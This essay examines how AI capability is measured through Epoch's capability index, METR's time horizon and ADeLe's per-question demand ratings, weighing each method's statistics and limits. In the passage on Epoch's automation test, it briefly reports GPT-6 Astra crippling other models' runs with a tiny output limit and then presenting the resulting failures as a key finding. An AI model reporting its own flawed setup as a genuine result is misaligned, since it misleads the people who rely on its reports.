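The two tests of construct validity answer different questions, though Zhu presents their results as opposite verdicts. The three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by at least as much as for the four economic ones. This suggests that a single average misses something about the whole collection, not that the economic benchmarks are a separate group. The second test also doesn't show that the economic benchmarks add information of their own, because the eleven benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three economic ones. Testing that would have required hiding all four at once.

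### What the main factor follows

The main factor may largely reflect how big or how new a model is. Kearns analysed a leaderboard of open models and found that the main factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, this factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates, which explained about half of the variance in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could be zero.

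Kearns proposes a different statistical model, in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities and its capabilities affect its scores. The statistical model also allows for measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor no longer appeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size but ignore measurement error.

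Larger and newer models are better at most tasks, so removing the effects of size or release date would discard much of what someone tracking progress wants to measure. But for a buyer choosing between similar models, the differences that remain after removing them matter more.

As with the two halves of MMLU, those differences look small when the models span a wide range. Suppose a model's score on any benchmark is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that benchmark. If the general part has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and the specific part has one of 5, two benchmarks will correlate at 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Among models released in the same month, the general part might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the same two benchmarks would then correlate at 9/(9 + 25), or 0.26. The index can therefore be a poor guide to close rivals even if it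 is a good guide to models released a year apart.

### Few factors and jagged models

The paper on ADeLe, a method that rates each question by what it demands, argues that so few factors are incompatible with jaggedness. But one general ability can explain the scores of models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones, though this seems odd. An invented example shows how.

| | Algebra | Coding | Reading clocks |
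|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 45% | 6% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 55% | 8% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| Model 4 | 80% | 75% | 12% |
| People | 40% | 20% | 95% |

Across the four models, the three columns correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences. Yet every model is extremely jagged, since it usually fails at reading clocks, which people find easy. The index would treat reading clocks as just another difficult benchmark. If all four models had scored 6% on it, that column would have no effect on the factors, because factors only describe differences between models.

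A single scale can't explain the scores once people are included among the test-takers. Most people solve the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI almost perfectly and score close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite. A 2026 extension of the index included real scores from people and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. However, scores were available for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the statistical model didn't yield a single set of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The results therefore support having more than one ability much more strongly than they support having exactly four.

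It would take many factors to explain the scores if models were jagged in different ways. If one model failed at clocks, another at maps and a third at spelling, benchmarks for these skills would correlate weakly. The average correlation of 0.79 between Zhu's benchmarks suggests that such differences are small compared with the general differences between models. But this applies only to whole benchmarks, whose total scores don't show which questions each model failed.

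So a small number of factors is compatible with jagged models, but the ADeLe team's objection does apply to the stronger claim that a few factors fully describe what a model can and can't do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (November 2026) described Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in some important areas. This is consistent with the model's place at the top of the index, which ranks it against other models rather than people.

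### A scale that moves with its data

The ADeLe team also objects that such a scale shifts with the models and benchmarks included. Epoch AI accepts this and says new results can slightly change the values of models whose own data haven't changed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give them 169 and 166. Either refitting the scale or new scores for these two models could explain the difference. The gap between the two models differs by only one point across these sources, so comparisons may be more stable than the values.

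Ho and colleagues measured how much the choice of benchmarks matters by refitting the scale 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. With all the benchmarks, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. In 95% of the refits, the rise was between 0.43 and 0.64. The upward trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but its estimated speed can change by about a fifth. The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each skill counts. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any model's answers. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning.

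The units have no fixed meaning either, so readers can't tell what a model with an index of 160 can do without looking at results for other models or at particular benchmarks. Converting a gap into time makes it easier to interpret. The 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.7 or 0.8 of the original units, depending on the version of Claude, so the best models gained about 13 to 16 index points a year. At that pace, a 3-point lead equals two or three months of progress.

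Epoch also says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores just as well. The two shapes can space the same models differently, so predicting scores well doesn't establish that equal distances on the scale represent equal gains. On the original scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.0 units) is much larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.6), although the later step impressed many people less. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable.

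The spacing matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' yearly gain almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. They also tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch warns about errors in the underlying scores too. Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch also includes results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. Some evidence indicates that makers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind than their index scores show. Highly specialised models can also score low on the index even when they are very good in their own field.

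Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to show some of these differences. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 170.

### Two tied models on Epoch's own work

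In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported how leading models did on work from their own organisation, Epoch. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, one attempt at each task and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Epoch judged the results by the criteria it uses for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

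Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% on a task is still a failure, because Epoch would reject the work or send it back for revision. In one task, Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. But the tasks aren't a random sample of Epoch's work. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and keeping it would probably have raised the average.

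The test in November included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard for employees. But GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2.

A gap of this size between tied models is not unusual. Ho and colleagues' predictions for a single benchmark were typically off by about 10 points. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted difference between their scores will typically be off by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Two models with the same index would then differ by 17 points or more on almost a quarter of benchmarks. This estimate is rough, because the 10-point error comes from older models and ordinary benchmarks, but it shows that a tie on the index is weak evidence that two models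 are equally good at any particular kind of work.

The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the November test again had 11 tasks with one attempt each, and the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a different winner on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

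## METR's time horizon, success rate by task length

Unlike Epoch's index, METR's time horizon has a familiar unit: human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The model's own working time doesn't count, and is usually much shorter.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to convert data to a new format by working out the rules from examples, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

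Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings. Each model tried every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

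The last step fits the S-shaped curve of item response theory to each model's results, with length in place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log length))).

A program finds the horizon and slope that make the model's results most likely. P is one half when the task length equals the horizon. Task length is measured with a clock rather than estimated from the models' answers, so adding new models doesn't change it.

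### A failed short task and a solved long one

Suppose a model tries 12 tasks eight times each, with two tasks for each length, measured by how long they take people. Its success rate falls steadily as the tasks get longer, except that it always fails one of the two 4-minute tasks and always passes one of the two 256-minute tasks.

| Length in minutes | Passes on first task | Passes on second task | Fitted curve | Curve without the two exceptions |
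|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 98% |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 73% | 90% |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | 58% | 68% |
| 64 | 3 | 3 | 42% | 32% |
| 256 | 1 | 8 | 27% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 2% |

Both curves cross 50% at 32 minutes, so the 50% horizon alone would not reveal the exceptions. One exception is eight times shorter than 32 minutes and the other eight times longer, so on a logarithmic scale their effects on the horizon cancel out. But they make the curve much flatter. It now gives the model an 84% chance of passing one-minute tasks, although the model passed all 16 attempts at them. The task length at which it predicts 80% success falls from 8.6 minutes to 1.7.

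### The 80% horizon and consistency

On the curve, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/slope), so the ratio between the two depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour. A model with the same chance of failing in every minute of human work would have a ratio of only about three.

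A shallow curve means that task length poorly predicts which tasks a model will pass. It doesn't show that the model's results vary when it repeats the same task. In the invented example, the two tasks that flattened the curve had the same outcome in all eight runs.

Telling these cases apart requires looking at repeated runs of the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes such runs for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore partly like model A from the first section, which always fails the same items, and partly like model B, which fails at random. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 26 models and 228 tasks, and found that all of a model's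 runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the figure would be about 60%.

Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't separate measurements. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve after counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR had few tasks as long as 12 hours, so the 50% horizon depends mostly on extending the curve's decline from shorter tasks. The change made that decline steeper, so the curve reached 50% at a shorter task length.

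Many users need a model to succeed far more often than 80% of the time. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that number is unreliable. In a post on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

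### The figures from November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which is a little over threefold growth in a year.

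The 27-hour figure isn't directly comparable with older ones because the tasks have changed. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 68 hours by November. Either the new tasks are harder for their length or the 12-hour estimate was too high. That estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

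Time horizons are getting harder to measure, partly because the old tasks, none longer than 30 hours, are too short for current models. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to time, since several professionals might each have to spend a week on one. Cotra notes that researchers more often guess the lengths of long tasks, and METR's analysis suggests that only 80% of such guesses are within a factor of four of the true length.

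Long projects also tend to have no automatic test for success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve fitted only to checkable tasks doesn't reflect these weaknesses.

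### Whether hours are a natural unit

The main argument for the time horizon is that hours have a meaning outside the test. What ten points on a benchmark mean depends on which questions its designers included, and if they add 50 easy ones, every model's percentage rises. But adding 50 short tasks to METR's collection should leave the horizons roughly unchanged if the curve fits well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for comparing very different kinds of tasks.

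Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Successive doublings of the time horizon may represent different amounts of improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports Lewis on this point. METR had assumed a straight-line relation between difficulty for models and the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length overall, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal proportional increases in time horizon therefore don't represent equal gains in capability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

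The number of hours also depends on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes could count as 50 minutes to three hours of work. METR's figures are closest to the time a new employee or freelancer would need.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for METR's tasks, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times longer. The estimates are converted from models' scores on Epoch's index, so they include the errors of that conversion. If the companies also measured task length by the time taken by employees who knew the code, that alone could explain a factor of 5 to 18. Messier work at the companies may explain some of the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that models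 did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, though models improved at a similar rate on these tasks.

### Tasks outside software

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours, because METR's test tasks are mostly software tasks and come with clear instructions.

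METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. According to METR's post on limitations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

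In some areas, task length hardly predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relation on video-understanding tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect how many hours a job takes, and METR's author says he still doesn't know why there is no relation.

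The ADeLe Team found in its own tests that a rating of how long a task would take people predicted success very well. But the team argues that length is one demand among many, and that including the others improves predictions substantially. Length also predicts success well across the full range of METR's software tasks, but a buyer can't assume the same for other work, or convert a time horizon for software into one for bookkeeping, for example.

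### Uncertain horizons and a steadier trend

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even by accident. To check for this, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, but even if the high scores were legitimate, much of the model's estimated horizon depended on those few tasks.

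METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's author doesn't defend the individual figures, and writes that he has no idea whether the true value for this model is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he stands by the long-run growth rate. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196 days.

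The growth rate is steadier than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but would still double just as often. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

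An error that grows with task length would do more harm. If METR overestimates the length of only its longest tasks, the newest models' horizons will be too high and growth will seem to speed up. METR's author concedes that most of the longer tasks had no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and growth look too slow. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this.

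## ADeLe, rating each question by what it demands

METR's curve relates success to one property of a task, its length. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, rates each question on 18 properties, including volume, which is roughly how long a person would need to answer it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, designed it to predict whether a given model will answer a new question correctly. An average score can't do this because it gives the same estimate for every question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, for example, but that figure doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest.

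### Eighteen ratings for one question

Eleven of the demands are general abilities and five are areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, can make any question harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, for instance in training data. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

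For each of the 18 demands, a rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. GPT-4o reads a question with one rubric at a time and picks a level for each demand. The researchers rated 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks this way. Zhou and colleagues give the ratings of three questions in the supplement.

| Demand | Patient | Baron Todd | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
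| Attention and scanning | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing what one does and doesn't know | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 1 |
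| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Formal sciences | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Natural sciences | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The question about the patient needs little arithmetic but a lot of medical knowledge, so a model that fails it may still be good at arithmetic.

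The levels are meant to be comparable across demands. A question is at level 3, for example, if between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer it. A random group of 1,000 people then has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can, but a group of 100 does not. With each higher level, the share of people who can answer falls by a factor of about ten. The researchers used this as a rule of thumb when they wrote the rubrics and have not yet checked it by testing people.

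### From ratings to abilities

To measure a model's ability in an area such as natural sciences, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of ability the questions demand in that area and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's score is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B scores 4.3 in natural sciences.

Since most questions make several demands, the curve for each demand uses only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. The question about the patient counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5. The one about Baron Todd counts at level 3 towards the curves for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality. If a model gets it wrong, its estimated abilities in all three fall slightly, although it may have lacked only one.

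This ability score is less sensitive to the mix of questions than an average is. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for its natural sciences curve. If the 699 hardest were repeated 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability score, would stay the same. Adding other models doesn't change the score either, because each curve uses only one model's results. However, according to the supplement, the curves do depend on how the demands are correlated in the collection. If most questions that need level-4 logic also need level-4 abstraction, a model that is weak only at abstraction will seem weak at logic too.

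The researchers tested 15 models: six from OpenAI (ranging from Babbage-002 to o1), five Llama 3 models, and four small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason before answering were better at logic, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds, though the last result rests on only about 300 questions.

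### Predicting single answers

The predictor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. For each language model, the researchers trained a forest on the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model had solved it. The forest then estimated the model's chance of success on questions that weren't in the training data.

They scored these estimates with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model solved had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it failed. If the estimates were 90%, 70% and 40% for three solved questions and 60% and 30% for two failed ones, the solved question would have the higher estimate in five of the six pairs of a solved and a failed question. The AUROC would be 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

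The paper compares the ratings with two other predictors that learn from the text of the questions. One is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The other is a random forest that uses the average of numerical codes for the words in each question. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4o and o1. The figures for unseen benchmarks and for the two text-based predictors come from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues (2025).

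| Predictor | Model predicted | New questions, familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| Demand ratings | o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.710 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 0.879 | 0.831 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | o1 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| Word codes | GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.789 | 0.398 |
| Word codes | o1 | 0.810 | 0.730 | 0.404 |

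On familiar tasks, the forest trained on the ratings did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama. Once the questions had been rated, training the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The forest's probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average.

The advantage of the ratings should be clearest on unseen benchmarks, where a predictor can't rely on familiar wording. For the nine models that don't reason before answering, the AUROC of the predictor using the ratings was on average 0.08 higher than the fine-tuned Llama's. The evidence is weakest for reasoning models, the kind that now leads. The average difference for the six tested was only 0.02. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker prediction partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 solved 84%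 of the collection.

Predicting from a model's overall average gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same estimate. A fairer comparison on familiar tasks would use the model's average on the benchmark each question came from. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so knowing the benchmark already helps a lot in predicting whether the model will solve a question. If all 20 benchmarks were the same size, these averages alone would give an AUROC of about 0.81. The ratings' 0.88 is better, but by much less than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. The paper's pooled figures don't show how well the ratings distinguish solved from failed questions within a single benchmark, where a model's inconsistency is most puzzling. The results for unseen tasks are harder to explain by benchmark averages, since the predictor had no results for those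 tasks.

### When an easy question is hard in another way

ADeLe can explain some apparent inconsistency by showing that questions with the same label demand different things. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was tested on four sets of questions that supposedly test reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, 13.3% on the harder half, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question needs levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while the harder OlymMATH problems need about 4 or 5. GPQA needs less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more knowledge of natural and applied sciences.

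A model can also fail because of a question's volume. Ten simple additions need no more quantitative ability than one, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake.

The researchers also checked whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. For each ability a benchmark claims to test, they required an average rating of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. All other demands had to average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that met the first condition was attention and scanning, which a model needs to find the right details in a patient's notes.

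The ADeLe Team later turned this check into percentages for 14 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it listed the demands that the benchmark claimed to measure or did measure, then calculated the percentage that were in both groups. The highest score was 40%, for SciBench, and nine benchmarks scored 0%. The scoring is harsh because the first condition requires a wide range of difficulty. A set of mathematics problems all at level 4 would fail that condition, though it could be a good test of whether a model can do mathematics at that level.

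### One missing ability

A model seems to fail when a question demands more of some ability than the model has. The supplement tests a formula that uses the abilities directly. For each of the 18 demands, the formula turns the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, using the curve of item response theory with a slope of 1. It then combines these 18 chances and the chance of guessing correctly with a generalised mean. The version with the best average AUROC (0.76) takes the fourth root of each number, averages the roots and raises the result to the fourth power. Its AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for o1.

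The formula's estimates don't fit the simple explanation well. Suppose a model's abilities exceed all 18 demands of an open-ended question by three levels, and the answer can't be guessed. The formula gives the model a 77% chance of success. If one ability is instead two levels below the demand, the estimate falls only to 70%, even though the question may be impossible without that ability. The random forest can learn sharper rules, but then readers can't work out its predictions by comparing a model's profile with a question's.

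*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, which treats each skill as either mastered or not and expects a model to solve a question only if it has mastered every skill required. The method allows for slips by models that have all the required skills and lucky guesses by models that don't.

### What the ratings can't predict

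In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues say that adding demands or extending the scales beyond 5 could remove some of the remaining uncertainty. They attribute the rest to lucky guesses, memorised questions, random variation in a model's answers, sensitivity to wording, and mistakes in the ratings or the grading.

ADeLe has particular trouble with wording. Two slightly different wordings of a question will usually get the same ratings, so the predictor will give them nearly the same chance of being solved, even if the model always solves one and always fails the other. The ratings therefore can't explain the changes that Faghih and colleagues found when they reworded questions. They could explain some of the effect of adding an irrelevant clause, because the clause makes the relevant information harder to identify.

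A low AUROC doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Model B from the first section solves every item with probability 0.9, so even a perfect predictor would give all its items the same estimate and score 0.5. For model A, which always fails the same ten items, a perfect predictor would score 1. Zhou and colleagues counted one answer per question, so they can't say how close their models are to either case. Repeated runs would help distinguish them. If a model fails a question every time despite a high estimate, the ratings have probably missed something, or the answer key is wrong. If it fails only occasionally, noise is the more likely cause.

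Some models also fail questions that make almost no demands. Their fitted curves start well below 100% at level 0, and the supplement suggests reading this starting point as the model's basic reliability. But the starting point is an extrapolation, because no question in the collection is rated 0 on every demand. The curve also has no separate term for random lapses, so a model that occasionally failed easy questions would get a flatter curve, as in the invented example for METR's time horizon.

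### Ratings by a language model

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated samples of 50 questions for each demand, with three people per question, and settled larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. On a six-level scale, that corresponds to a typical difference of roughly one level. Under the researchers' rule, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people can answer a question. The five raters also co-wrote the paper and so knew the rubrics better than most people would. Ratings by outsiders would be a stronger test of whether the rubrics are clear.

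GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its ratings may reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, but that can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o was also the most predictable model on familiar tasks for the two predictors that didn't use the ratings. The way the researchers cleaned the data may also have contributed. They removed about 12% of questions because two language models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right, which left the questions where its results were clearest. Predictions were similar when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions, and moderately worse when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did.

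### Demands chosen in advance

The general abilities come from research on people, animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues prefer a fixed list to factor analysis because the factors change when researchers add new models to the data. But their list may include demands that matter little for language models and omit important ones.

The supplement tests shorter lists of ratings, including one with only six: knowing what one does and doesn't know, unguessability, formal sciences, abstraction, logic and identifying relevant information. With these six, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar tasks but hardly changed on unseen benchmarks, from 0.747 to 0.742. For o1, it rose from 0.710 to 0.737 on unseen benchmarks. The three ratings that aren't abilities or knowledge (atypicality, volume and unguessability) reached 0.74 by themselves on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on unseen benchmarks.

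The researchers warn against settling on a short list because the most useful ratings differed between model families. For example, spatial reasoning and natural sciences mattered more for the distilled DeepSeek models than for Llama. That is a good reason to keep the longer list for diagnosis. But good predictions don't show that all 18 demands correspond to separate abilities, since a third as many ratings predict almost as well. The ADeLe Team later wrote that the initial choice of abilities isn't that important, as long as someone tests which ones predict a model's results.

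### Newer models

Every model in the study is now old, and the scales are too short even for the strongest of them, whose success rates were still well above zero at level 5. To complete each curve, the researchers added an imaginary point at level 20 with an assumed success rate of zero and gave it half of the total weight in the fit, so ability scores above 5 depend heavily on that assumption. For stronger models, the researchers propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10. They would also need many more questions at those levels.

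The rubrics cover only text, so they would need new demands to explain the failures with images that dominate Humanity's First Exam. Other researchers have begun to extend the approach. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe in work on measuring propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides one subject, mathematics, much more finely. It lists 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and graph theory, and 13 thinking skills, such as breaking down a problem. A language model marks which of the 35 each question needs, and experts check a tenth of its work. Unlike ADeLe's ratings, the marks are yes or no, so a simple equation and a very hard one can have the same marks.

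The researchers then estimate the abilities of 41 models and the difficulty of the questions together, using a version of item response theory that allows for many abilities. A small neural network combines the abilities each question needs, and it is constrained so that more of any ability never lowers the predicted chance of success. With this method, a model's profile depends on the other 40 models, unlike in ADeLe.

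The difficulty of new questions is unknown, so the method gives them all the same middle value and relies on the marks. According to the abstract, its AUROCs are 0.80 to 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 for questions from another. These can't be compared directly with ADeLe's figures, which come from a much more varied set of questions.

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with a model's overall accuracy and with ordinary item response theory, but both baselines score exactly 0.5 because they give every new question the same estimate. A better baseline would predict each question from the average success of all 41 models on questions with the same marks. If this baseline did as well as their method, the method would have learned which topics are hard for models in general, and the individual profiles would add little.

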